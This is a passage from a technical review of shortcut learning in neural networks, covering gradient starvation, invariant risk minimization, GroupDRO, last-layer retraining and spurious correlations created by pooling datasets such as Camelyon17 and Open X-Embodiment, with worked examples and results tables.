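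*Gradient starvation* is the effect in which learning one feature deprives another of gradient. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reviews two results that much of this literature builds on. Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that the weights for a simple feature receive steady gradients while those for a complex feature fluctuate, and that networks can rely on the simple feature even when it is less predictive. Pezeshki and colleagues, who introduced the term, proved that the stronger one feature is, the less a trained network responds to another. The 2026 paper notes that they did not explicitly show the gradients shrinking during training, so their proof is more about the trained network than about how training produces it.

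Training may also reinforce a shortcut that already affects the network's output. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, propose that each layer gives more weight to the inputs that most change the output. They trained a network to detect lipstick in CelebA photographs with 90.8% accuracy. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points, but replacing the eye region lowered it by 27.2. The evidence for the mechanism is mostly correlational, although they prove it for some simplified ways of training.

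### A proof for one small network

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow this competition through training in a network that learns its own features. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is

y = −x₁·x₂,

so it is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they match. This is the "exclusive or" (XOR) function, and neither number says anything about the label by itself. The third number, x₃, is the spurious feature. It equals the label except in a share λ of examples, and all the other numbers are noise. The network has p ReLU neurons,

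f(x) = (1/p) · Σ aⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x),

and training adjusts both the input weights wⱼ and the output weights aⱼ, using a fresh batch of examples at every step.

The theorem needs the following conditions, where C is a large constant, θ is the size of the initial weights and η is the learning rate:

- Exceptions are very rare, with λ much smaller than 1/log(d), so their share shrinks to zero as d grows.
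- The initial weights are small, with θ between d^(−C/2) and 1/log(d)^(5C).
- Batches contain far more than d·log(d)⁶/θ² examples.
- The number of neurons is between log(d)⁵ and d^C, and the learning rate is between log(d)/d^C and 1/log(d)³.

Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C), training for about log(d)/η steps gives an accuracy of at least 1 − d^(−C) when x₃ matches the label and at most d^(−C) when it does not, so the network gets almost every exception wrong. (Slightly fewer steps are enough for the larger initial weights that the theorem allows.) Without the spurious feature, the same kind of network learns XOR in about the same number of steps.

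Training goes through three phases:

1. In a very short first phase, each neuron's weight on x₃ takes the same sign as its output weight, so that every neuron pushes the answer toward x₃.
2. The weights on x₃ then grow exponentially. The weights for XOR grow at a similar rate relative to their size, but they begin with a push that is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the network answers with x₃ on nearly every input.
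3. For most of training, the weights on x₃ keep growing but more slowly, and they suppress the learning of XOR.

The suppression has two causes. The first is the shrinking gradient described above, since the network already has a comfortable margin on nearly all examples. The second is that once the weight on x₃ is large, x₃ determines whether a ReLU neuron is on or off. Because XOR has no linear relation to the label, the neuron can learn it only from examples in which x₁ and x₂ determine this instead.

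The proof applies only to a two-layer network with a linear shortcut and one kind of signal, and it doesn't cover longer training. The condition on exceptions is also strict, but only the third phase depends on it.

### When a network later abandons a shortcut

If exceptions make up a constant share λ of the data, the weight on x₃ eventually grows past the point where the exceptions balance the other examples, a margin of log((1 − λ)/λ), and then begins to shrink. This gives the network another chance to learn XOR. In simulations by LaBonte and Muthukumar with 100 inputs and 10 neurons, XOR stayed suppressed when exceptions were 10% of the data, but with a larger share, several neurons learned it around step 500. Other neurons still responded to x₃, so the network kept the shortcut.

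They also calculate when XOR overtakes x₃ in an idealized single neuron. In units of 1/η steps, the time is

log( √γ / s ) / ( 2λ(1 − λ)γ ), with γ = log((1 − λ)/λ),

where s is the initial strength of the XOR feature. For s = 0.01, the formula gives about 18 units if 5% of examples are exceptions, 59 if 1% are and 404 if 0.1% are. These times mean little for a real network, but they illustrate how quickly recovery slows as exceptions become rare.

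Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, found a similar pattern in images. They added a colored border to CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and varied how often the border's color matched the class. They trained a network for 200 passes through the data, then tested it on images without borders. Accuracy fell as the match rate rose, from 78.2% at a rate of 0.5 to 74.8% at 0.8, 58.5% at 0.95 and 10.2% at 1.0, which is no better than guessing.

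Truong and Truong explain such results through *weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. They argue that a shortcut solution needs larger weights than one based on the object, so that weight decay slowly moves the network from the first to the second. The predicted delay is proportional to

(1/(ηλ)) · log(V_shortcut / V_core),

where λ is now the strength of weight decay and each V is the sum of squared weights in one solution.

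The drop from 78.2% to 10.2% is not much evidence for this explanation, because weight decay was the same throughout. When every border matches, the training data contain no example that would penalize using it, so almost any theory would predict a failure. A more relevant test fixed the match rate at 0.95 and changed the weight decay:

| Weight decay | Predicted result | Accuracy without borders |
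|---|---|---|
| 0.001–0.01 | Shortcut persists | 58–69% |
| 0.05–0.3 | Delayed move to the object | 55–58% |
| 0.5–1.0 | Learning suppressed | 26–44% |

The best accuracy came from the weakest weight decay, where the shortcut should have persisted. The predicted relation between weight decay and delay also failed in this experiment. The ResNet-18 results give the theory some support, with accuracy of 78.1% at a weight decay of 0.1, compared with 73.9% at 0.01 and 74.7% at 1.0. But another version of that network, which differed only in how it normalized its internal activity, reached only 50.5% even though its weights shrank by almost the same amount. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between 7% and 9% at every setting. The paper also contradicts itself on its central assumption, defining the shortcut solution as the one with larger weights and later arguing that the network reaches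 it first because that solution has smaller weights.

In *grokking*, a network begins to do well on new data long after it has fitted its training data. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) finds that this delay can occur without weight decay, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) attributes grokking to the learning rate relative to the size of the weights, rather than to their size alone. According to *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026), a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient, also appears in models whose features never change. Correctly predicting the timing of grokking would therefore not show that a network had exchanged one feature for another.

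A network can also shift toward a shortcut late in training. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to tell airplanes from trucks in photographs. Each photograph had a small star in the corner, and the star's color indicated the class. The network soon fitted nearly all its training images and had a test accuracy of about 80%. Much later, test accuracy rose to 99.4% because the network had learned to use the star, which was also in the test images.

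Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a different account, based on the amount of data. They treat learning as choosing the shortest description of the labels, where a description is a rule plus a list of corrections to its mistakes. Correcting a rule that is wrong 5% of the time takes about 0.29 bits per example, so a perfect rule that takes 1,000 more bits to describe gives a shorter total description after about 3,500 examples. More data can therefore rule out a trivial shortcut, but it can also lead a network to adopt an unreliable feature if that feature is the more complicated one. In their experiments on partly artificial data, networks changed features in the order the theory predicts. However, Paren found that more distinct examples sometimes slowed a Transformer's learning so much that it ended up less accurate after a fixed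 number of steps.

### Where in the network shortcuts form

To find out which layers are responsible for a shortcut, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, divided image classifiers into six blocks. They trained some blocks on clean data, where the spurious feature carried no information, and others on data with the shortcut. They then measured errors on clean test images. For the blocks nearest the input, they define two quantities:

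- *Spurious feature encoding* is how much the error falls if these blocks learn from clean data while the later blocks still learn from data with the shortcut.
- *Core feature forgetting* is how much extra error remains if these blocks learn from data with the shortcut while the later blocks learn from clean data.

The networks encoded the shortcut mostly before the last layer, across more than one block, and the depth depended on the feature. When the shortcut was a handwritten digit blended into the corner of CIFAR-10 images, the second and third blocks of a small vision Transformer accounted for about 80% of the encoding. On CelebA, where the spurious feature was the person's sex, the fifth block accounted for about 60% in all four architectures. This fits the idea that early layers respond to small visual patterns and later ones to more abstract properties. Because the depth varies, it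 is hard to recommend one set of layers to freeze or retrain for every dataset.

Forgetting was concentrated in the last layer, which accounted for 67% to 88% of it in networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned with one common optimizer and a nearly perfect shortcut. These percentages are the share of the extra error that disappears if the last layer alone learns from clean data. The earlier layers must therefore have kept much of what was needed to recognize the object, so the term "forgetting" is a little misleading. ResNet-18, for example, had an error of 2.1% on Waterbirds after clean training and 18.2% after training with the shortcut. Training only the last layer on clean data would have lowered the 18.2% to about 7.4%.

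### Whether networks learn core features but fail to use them

The same idea had already motivated a popular remedy, which Kirichenko and colleagues proposed in 2022. They trained a network with ERM, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on held-out data with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy improved considerably. The usual interpretation was that ERM had already learned the core feature and that the only fault was in the last layer, which gave the feature too little weight. In later experiments, retraining could help even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data, which suggested that retraining itself was useful.

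*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tested that suggestion on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues first suspected that ERM collapses all training images of a class into nearly identical embeddings, and that retraining on unseen images reverses this. They found no such collapse during training of the usual length. They then varied the ratio of small to large groups in both the training and the held-out data, keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining clearly outperformed ERM only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. Earlier methods that seemed to work without group labels had improved the balance indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples the first network got wrong.

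This result counts against retraining as a remedy in itself, but not against the claim about core features. Hill and colleagues also found that retraining only the last layer often gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network with the same balance. A linear layer could not do this unless the frozen embeddings already contained most of the information about the core feature. Whitening also supports the claim, since it only rescales the embeddings. However, *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* cites two studies in which changing the last layer was not enough.

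Pretraining may explain much of the success of last-layer retraining. Hill and colleagues started from networks pretrained on ImageNet or large collections of text, which could probably recognize many features of birds or sentences before being trained on the benchmark. If so, last-layer retraining shows that fine-tuning didn't erase those features, but it is weaker evidence about whether ERM would learn them from data with a shortcut. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* reports that a network without pretraining was less affected by the core feature on Waterbirds.

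The XOR theorem describes an extreme case in which the network barely learns the core feature, so a new last layer would have almost no core signal to use. In the simulations, when exceptions are common enough, separate neurons respond to XOR and to x₃, so a new last layer could give the x₃ neurons less weight.

Image experiments also suggest that a network may only partly represent the core feature. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) used images that join a handwritten digit to a CIFAR photograph, where either half is enough to determine the label. Ordinary networks ignore the photograph. Yunis trained networks in successive rounds designed to make them learn more of the available features, then used probes to test how well the middle layers represented the photograph. Networks from early rounds did substantially worse than those from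 later ones, so information about the photograph was harder to extract from the early networks, not just unused.

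## What several labelled training environments make possible

Pooled training data cannot reveal which of two predictive features is stable, as Lin and colleagues' two worlds showed. If each example is labelled with its environment, a learner can keep only the features whose relation to the answer is the same in every environment. This requires someone to record where each example came from, but not to guess the shortcut in advance.

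### From invariant causal prediction to invariant risk minimization

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen developed this idea in 2016 as *invariant causal prediction*. They assume that environments can differ in any way except in how the direct causes of the label produce it. A regression that predicts the label from those causes should then have errors with the same distribution in every environment. Their method searches for a subset of the measured variables that passes this test.

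Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with a cause X₁, a quantity to predict Y, and an effect X₂:

X₁ = noise(σ²), Y = X₁ + noise(σ²), X₂ = Y + noise(1),

where the value in parentheses is the variance of that noise term. In one training environment σ² is 10, and in the other it is 20. The best linear predictions of Y have these coefficients:

| Predict Y from | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
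| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.09 for X₁, 0.91 for X₂ | 0.05 for X₁, 0.95 for X₂ |

Only the rule that uses X₁ alone is the same in both environments. On the pooled data, ERM gives X₂ a weight of 0.94 and X₁ a weight of 0.06, because this rule has an average squared error of 0.94, compared with 15 for X₁ alone. In a new environment where σ² is 0.1, the noise in X₂ is much larger than the variation in Y, so the pooled rule has an error of 0.88, compared with 0.10 for X₁ alone.

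Invariant causal prediction would not find X₁ in this example either, because the errors in predictions from X₁ have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The method also requires linear relations, and its search grows exponentially with the number of variables. It suits photographs poorly because a single pixel is not a plausible cause of the label "cow".

*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, learns the features instead of choosing among measured variables. A network Φ turns each input into a representation, and a simple classifier w turns the representation into an answer. With Rₑ for the average loss in environment e, the objective is

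minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to w being the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment separately.

For the usual losses, this condition means that a given value of the representation has the same average label in every environment where it occurs. A representation of the background fails this condition if images with grass are labelled "cow" 80% of the time in one country and 90% in another, because each country would need its own classifier.

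The condition is hard to enforce, since checking it requires solving a separate minimization for every environment. The practical version replaces it with a penalty:

minimize Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

Here Φ is the whole predictor, and w is only a number that multiplies its output. If the derivative is zero in an environment, making the predictor slightly more or less confident would not lower the loss there. The constant λ sets the weight of invariance relative to accuracy. Fixing w at 1 loses no generality in the linear case, because rescaling Φ has the same effect as changing w.

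### The colored digits

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST to test this method. They gave handwritten digits from 0 to 4 one label and those from 5 to 9 the other, then flipped 25% of the labels at random, so the digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time in every environment. They colored each image red or green to match its label after flipping in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

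In the pooled training data, color is right 85% of the time and shape 75%. As with the cows and camels, the best rule is to follow the more accurate cue whenever the two disagree. A learner that minimizes pooled errors should therefore end up following color alone, with 85% accuracy in training and 10% at test.

A rule based on color has to use the same confidence in both environments, but comparing them shows that no single level fits both. The best level for the pooled data, 85%, is too high for the first environment (80%) and too low for the second (90%). An output of log(0.85/0.15), or 1.73, corresponds to 85% confidence, so the derivative in the penalty is 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.80), or 0.087, in the first environment and −0.087 in the second. The penalty squares these derivatives, so they don't cancel, and their sum is 0.015. A rule based on shape with 75% confidence has no penalty. Its logarithmic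 loss, added over the two environments, is 1.12, compared with 0.85 for the color rule, so λ must exceed about 19 for the shape rule to have the lower objective.

The trained networks had the following accuracies, averaged over ten runs:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule based on shape | 75% | 75% |

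ERM's training accuracy was above 85%, so the network must also have memorized some of the randomly flipped labels. IRM recovered most of the accuracy of a network without access to color. However, its accuracy in the training environments was almost 17 points lower than ERM's, which would make it a poor choice for a designer who expected to encounter only those environments.

### Pooled training responds to the average

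Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, examines whether including varied environments in the training data weakens a shortcut without a special objective. The setting is simple enough to solve exactly. Each input consists of one core feature and one spurious feature, and each feature points to one of two labels. The core feature is right with probability c in every environment, while the spurious feature's accuracy varies between environments and averages s̄ in training. The two features err independently, and the learner is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

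In this model the pooled loss depends on the environments only through s̄, so the variation between environments that IRM relies on has no effect on ERM. For example, training environments in which color is right 80% and 90% of the time produce the same classifier as two environments at 85%, or one at 70% and one at 100%.

If the core feature is imperfect, the classifier follows the spurious feature whenever s̄ is greater than c. Li shows this by swapping the two weights. The swap leaves the penalty on large weights unchanged and lowers the expected loss by

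(s̄ − c) · (w_core − w_spurious),

so when s̄ is larger than c, any solution that puts more weight on the core feature is worse than its mirror image. At test, the resulting classifier makes more errors than the core feature alone would by c − s_test, where s_test is the spurious feature's accuracy there. This difference is negative if the spurious feature is still the better guide.

The situation changes if the core feature is always right. Training still gives the spurious feature a positive weight, but always a smaller one than the core feature's, so the classifier never makes a mistake in any environment. A correlation in training, a learned shortcut and a failure at test are therefore separate events, as these cases show:

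| Core feature right | Spurious feature right in training | Spurious feature right at test | Feature that decides | Test error | Test error using the core feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | 10% | Core | 0% | 0% |
| 77.5% | 90% | 85% | Spurious | 15% | 22.5% |
| 77.5% | 90% | 35% | Spurious | 65% | 22.5% |
| 75% | 85% | 10% | Spurious | 90% | 25% |

The last row corresponds to the colored digits. The two rows above it match Li's simulations, which used the same training distribution and changed only the test environment. Nobody could have told from the training data which environment the classifier would be tested in.

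In this model, an additional environment could help ERM by sufficiently weakening the correlation between color and label, without reversing it as the test environment does. If someone added a third, equally large set of colored digits, the average accuracy of color would fall below 75% if color were right less than 55% of the time in the new set.

This threshold is probably too high for neural networks. Li's learner receives both features directly and at the same scale, whereas a network has to extract them from an image. Hermann and colleagues found that networks can rely more on whichever feature is more available, even when it is less predictive, so the average may have to fall well below c before a network switches to shape.

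### How many environments invariance requires

Two environments were enough for the colored digits, but those images have only one spurious feature. With several spurious features, a learner can sometimes combine them into a mixture that looks stable. Suppose that the greenness and brightness of a photograph each have a variance of 1. In the first country, cows average +3 on greenness and +1 on brightness, and camels average −3 and −1. In the second country, cows average +1 and +3, and camels average −1 and −3. Each feature is unstable, but their sum averages +4 for cows and −4 for camels in both countries. The learner could not tell that the sum is spurious without data from a third country where those averages differ.

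Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that this is a general problem. In their model, the label determines the averages of some core features, which are the same in every environment, and of dₑ spurious features, which are not. The learner observes a linear mixture of all these features and has unlimited data from E environments. Their main result for this linear case has two parts:

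- If E is greater than dₑ, then, apart from degenerate cases, any nontrivial solution that satisfies IRM's condition ignores the spurious features entirely.
- If E is at most dₑ and the spurious averages are linearly independent across environments, some solution satisfies the condition, uses spurious features and has a lower loss than the best rule based on core features.

A mixture of spurious features looks stable if it has the same relation to the label in each environment. This condition gives E equations for dₑ adjustable weights, which have a solution when there are at least as many weights as equations. In the greenness example, a third environment in which cows averaged +1 on both features would rule out the sum.

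When there are few environments, IRM's objective favors the spurious solution because it has a lower loss. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor using only spurious features can satisfy IRM's invariance condition and outperform one using the core features on training environments where the mixture of spurious features is predictive enough.

An earlier condition of the same kind, from Arjovsky and colleagues, requires about d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments for inputs with d dimensions and a representation of rank r. For 10 core and 90 spurious features, that would be about 100 environments, compared with 91 under the later result. They called their condition pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. But real-world photographs could easily have dozens of spurious features, and few datasets have that many distinct sources.

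The results are worse for nonlinear networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only core features for inputs close to those seen in training and all features for inputs farther away. It looks almost perfectly invariant, since the share of training inputs on which it uses all features shrinks exponentially with the number of spurious features. In a test environment far enough from all the training environments, it behaves like a network trained with ERM, and it can be wrong on more than 97% of inputs if the correlations reverse. The same construction defeats several related methods, including one that penalizes differences in loss between environments.

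This proof shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. A rule that changes its behavior just outside the training data is complicated, and gradient descent may well find a simpler one instead. Still, the result means that a low IRM penalty cannot guarantee good performance in an environment unlike the training ones.

### How different the environments must be

Counting environments is only useful if they differ. Ten hospitals with the same scanner and the same patients amount to one environment. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure the difference with a quantity γ:

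γ² = E[ maxⱼ ( maxₑ μₑⱼ(x) − minₑ μₑⱼ(x) )² ],

where μₑⱼ(x) is the average value of spurious feature j in environment e among examples whose core features equal x. In the simplest case, γ is the largest gap between any two environments in the average of any one spurious feature.

A large γ is not enough. In the greenness example, greenness and brightness each differ considerably between the two countries, but their sum does not. Zhou and colleagues therefore also measure how much the environments vary in the direction where they vary least. If k of the d dimensions are core, covering every spurious direction takes at least d − k + 1 environments, which matches the count by Rosenfeld and colleagues.

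If the environments do cover every direction, with variation in proportion to γ, the number of examples needed from each environment is roughly

n* = C · k(d − k) / (|E| · γ²),

where |E| is the number of environments and C is a constant that depends on the noise. With well under n* examples, no method can reliably identify the core features, and above it the error shrinks steadily. Doubling the number of equally varied environments halves the requirement, while doubling γ cuts it to a quarter. If the spurious features behave identically in every environment, no amount of data is enough.

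Zhou and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data, mostly with 4 core features hidden among 20 and with 4 environments. The score is the share of the core features that a method correctly selected:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity γ from 0.1 to 0.6 | 20% | 100% |
| Examples from 200 to 2,000 | 70% | 100% |
| Core features from 8 to 3 | 73% | 100% |
| Signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 10 | 75% | 93% |

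Picking 4 features out of 20 at random would also score 20%, so at the lowest diversity the method apparently learned nothing. Four environments could be enough for 16 spurious features here, presumably because the method only had to choose among separate features, not rule out mixtures of them.

Computation may also be an obstacle. In the same kind of artificial data, trying every subset of features needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method to reach the same accuracy. Zhou and colleagues prove that, if a certain problem of finding a sparse signal is hard, there are cases with as few as two environments where exhaustive search succeeds with a manageable amount of data but no fast algorithm does. They motivate this assumption with known results but do not derive it from them. The assumption also concerns the worst case, and real images may be easier.

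The evidence from image data is harder to interpret. On a version of the colored digits, raising γ from 0 to 0.8 increased IRM's worst-group accuracy from 61% to 84%, but it also increased ERM's from 54% to 76%. Li's model predicts no change for ERM if only the variation between environments changes. Either the average strength of the color cue changed too, or the model leaves out something that affects real networks. These digits also seem to have been easier than the original ones, since overall accuracies reached 95%, which a shape rule could not do if 25% of the labels were random.

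For Waterbirds and CelebA, instead of varying γ directly, Zhou and colleagues compared a "low diversity" setting, where all environments share a strong correlation, with a "high diversity" setting that removes it. This comparison tests the effect of rebalancing the data, which should help any learner.

### What robustness to many shifts implies

The discussion so far has been about what a learner can extract from a given set of environments. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, instead start with an agent that already copes with a large set of shifts. They conclude that it must have learned a causal model of its environment, meaning a graph of which variables affect which, together with the probabilities involved.

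The theorem concerns an agent that makes one decision to maximize some utility. A shift is a *local intervention*, which changes the value of one variable without reference to the others, for instance by fixing, moving or reversing it. If we know the agent's best decision rule under every local intervention and every random mixture of them, then for almost all such decision problems we can reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility, including variables the agent never observes.

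The proof finds the points at which the agent's decision changes. For example, a doctor might be right to treat a patient under one intervention but wrong to do so under another. If one of the two happens at random, the best decision switches to treating once the first is likely enough. If it switches at a probability of 25%, the benefit of treating under the first intervention must be three times the harm of treating under the second. Many such switching points together determine the whole model.

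The agent does not have to be perfect. *Regret* is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. When regret is small, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to it, and the reconstructed graph may miss weak causal links. A third theorem gives the converse, that an agent with a good enough causal model can choose well under all such shifts.

The premises demand a great deal:

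- The agent must do well under interventions on every relevant variable, and under all mixtures of them, without retraining.
- The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, since otherwise one fixed answer would always work.
- The agent's decision must not affect the environment. This covers classification but not a robot or a game-playing agent whose actions change what happens next.

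The theorem allows the agent to know which shift has occurred, much as in-context risk minimization gives a network examples from its current environment. This makes the result stronger, because it also covers agents that cope without being told, since they could ignore the information. Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop the restriction on decisions. The title of a later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), suggests that someone has done so.

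Here, "learned" means that the agent's decision rules contain the same information as a causal model. The theorem does not imply that the network stores a causal graph or reasons with one.

An image classifier that passes tests in four or five new environments still falls far short of the theorem's premises, so its success is not evidence that it has learned a causal model. If the training data do not determine the causal structure, no training method can produce an agent that is robust in this sense. In Richens and Everitt's example of one feature and one label, even unlimited samples of the two together are generally not enough to determine whether the label causes the feature or the reverse, and the correct response to a shift depends on which it is.

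### Protecting the worst group

A different approach is to give up on finding invariant features and train directly for the worst case. *Group distributionally robust optimization* (GroupDRO) replaces ERM's average with a maximum over groups:

minimize over f: max over g of E[loss(f(x), y) | g].

In practice, the algorithm updates the network on all groups at every step but gives more weight to those that have had high losses.

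Whether GroupDRO chooses color or shape depends on how the groups are defined. If the groups were the two training environments of the colored digits, the color rule would have a worst error of 20% and the shape rule one of 25%, so GroupDRO would choose color. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a solution to this kind of worst-case training is also a solution to training on some weighted average of the environments. In any such average, the color rule is at least 80% accurate and the shape rule only 75%. If the groups are instead combinations of label and color, the color rule gets every image wrong in the groups where color and label disagree, so GroupDRO chooses shape. GroupDRO therefore needs someone to identify and label the spurious feature, whereas IRM needs only a record of which environment each example came from.

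Another difficulty is that a large network trained with ERM can fit every group in its training data almost perfectly and still rely on the background for new images, as the Waterbirds figures showed. The maximum loss over groups is then close to zero, which leaves GroupDRO almost nothing to correct. The 2019 paper that introduced the method for neural networks dealt with this through strong weight decay and early stopping. It also added C/√n_g to the loss of each group with n_g examples, because small groups generalize worse. On Waterbirds, this term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

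### Whether the special objectives beat ordinary training

Many papers after 2019 reported improvements over ERM, but each used its own datasets, networks and way of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common testbed, DomainBed, with seven multi-environment datasets and nine baseline algorithms. ERM matched the best published results across all the datasets when it was carefully implemented and tuned.

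Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also pointed out that every method in this area requires researchers to choose settings such as λ without access to the test environment. Choosing them by accuracy on held-out training data would favor the shortcut, for the same reason that a held-out test set fails to reveal it. They therefore argued that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

The DomainBed result remains an important piece of history, but it does not mean that nothing can improve on ERM. Zhou and colleagues suggest that shifts in such datasets are subtle and involve many features at once, whereas Waterbirds, CelebA and the colored digits each have one strong and highly variable spurious feature. Their own worst-group accuracies for 2026 fit that explanation:

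| Dataset and setting | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, strong shared correlation | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| Waterbirds, correlation removed | 84% | 86% | 87% |
| CelebA, strong shared correlation | 76% | 82% | 85% |
| CelebA, correlation removed | 89% | 90% | 91% |

When the correlation was strong, GroupDRO beat ERM by 11 points on Waterbirds and 9 on CelebA. But ERM trained without the correlation did better than GroupDRO trained with it, and the three methods differed by at most 3 points once it was removed. This agrees with the 2025 experiments by Hill and colleagues, in which retraining the last layer helped mainly when the new data were better balanced.

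In many applications, the exceptions are too rare to rebalance the data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five correction methods under such conditions. For most of their datasets, they used only 800 training and 200 validation images, and the correlation was so strong that each of the smallest groups had 8 training and 2 validation examples. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with ERM, then applied each method to the same biased network. They discuss IRM but did not test it.

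Besides last-layer retraining and GroupDRO, the tests included three methods that use explanations of the network's behavior. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the spurious feature and removes it. RR-ClArC continues training with a penalty on sensitivity to that direction. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) edits each image until the network changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the correct answer has changed. If it has not, the edit must have altered something irrelevant, so CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label.

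The following are worst-group accuracies for some of the datasets. Squares has artificial images in which the brightness of a small square determines the label. Camelyon17 has images of tissue samples that may contain cancer, and Follicles has images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth.

| Dataset and spurious feature | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | GroupDRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
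| Squares, background brightness | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| CelebA blond hair, sex | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Camelyon17, hospital (both classes skewed) | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| Camelyon17, hospital (one class skewed) | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 54.9% | 36.2% |
| Follicles, size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

CFKD had the highest accuracy averaged over groups in six of nine comparisons. Across all nine, it raised that average by about 19 points, compared with 7 for GroupDRO and 4 for last-layer retraining. Delzer and Bender conclude that explanation-based methods generally do better than the others.

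That conclusion needs qualification because Bender helped to develop CFKD, and the teacher in these experiments was a network trained on a balanced version of the data, which the other methods never had. In practice, a human expert would have to be the teacher and judge thousands of edited images. GroupDRO normally trains a network from the start instead of repairing a biased one. Last-layer retraining works best with held-out data, but here it reused training examples that the network had usually already memorized. Even so, GroupDRO improved the average over groups in all nine comparisons, so the study is better evidence that corrections can help than that any particular one is best.

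Images from the two hospitals in Camelyon17 have different color tints. In the more skewed version, one hospital supplies most of the cancer samples, so a model can use tint, which identifies the hospital, as a shortcut for predicting cancer. Mixing sources can therefore create spurious features as well as expose them, and the risk of creating them becomes more serious in large, fragmented datasets.

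The study also shows that these methods depend heavily on information that is often missing. Every method except CFKD needs group labels, so Delzer and Bender tried to obtain them by grouping similar heatmaps of what influenced each answer. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels. Marking the clusters by hand in plots of the heatmaps worked better, but gave usable labels for only five of the nine dataset versions. On the version of Camelyon17 with one skewed class, GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 75.6% with true labels to 38.6% with labels from these hand-marked clusters, which is lower than with no correction method at all. Choosing settings was also unreliable, because accuracy on a group with two validation images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

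## When large mixed datasets create shortcuts

Pooling datasets can create a correlation that none of them contains, as with the tinted tissue images from two hospitals in Camelyon17. Camera views can cause the same problem in robotics. Suppose every video from one laboratory shows a robot arm picking up a cup, filmed from the left, and every video from another shows an arm picking up a bowl, filmed from the right. The camera view never changes within either dataset, so it cannot predict anything there. In the combined data, it identifies the laboratory and therefore the object the arm should pick up. A network trained on both datasets could use the camera view to choose the object and ignore its instructions.

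Even adding images from a second scanner in the same hospital can create a shortcut. Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, trained networks to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays from one hospital with two scanners. Networks trained on images from a single scanner did much worse on the full test set, but adding the second scanner's images led to shortcut learning.

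Robot data are especially prone to this problem because varying the room, the camera and the task is expensive. A robot *policy* is a network that turns camera images, and usually a written instruction, into movements. Many policies are trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recorded robot episodes from many laboratories. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined 27 of its sub-datasets and found that they barely overlap in appearance, whereas large collections of web images overlap heavily. Most of the sub-datasets contain fewer than ten tasks, and only 165 of the 182,158 tasks in the collection appear in more than one sub-dataset.

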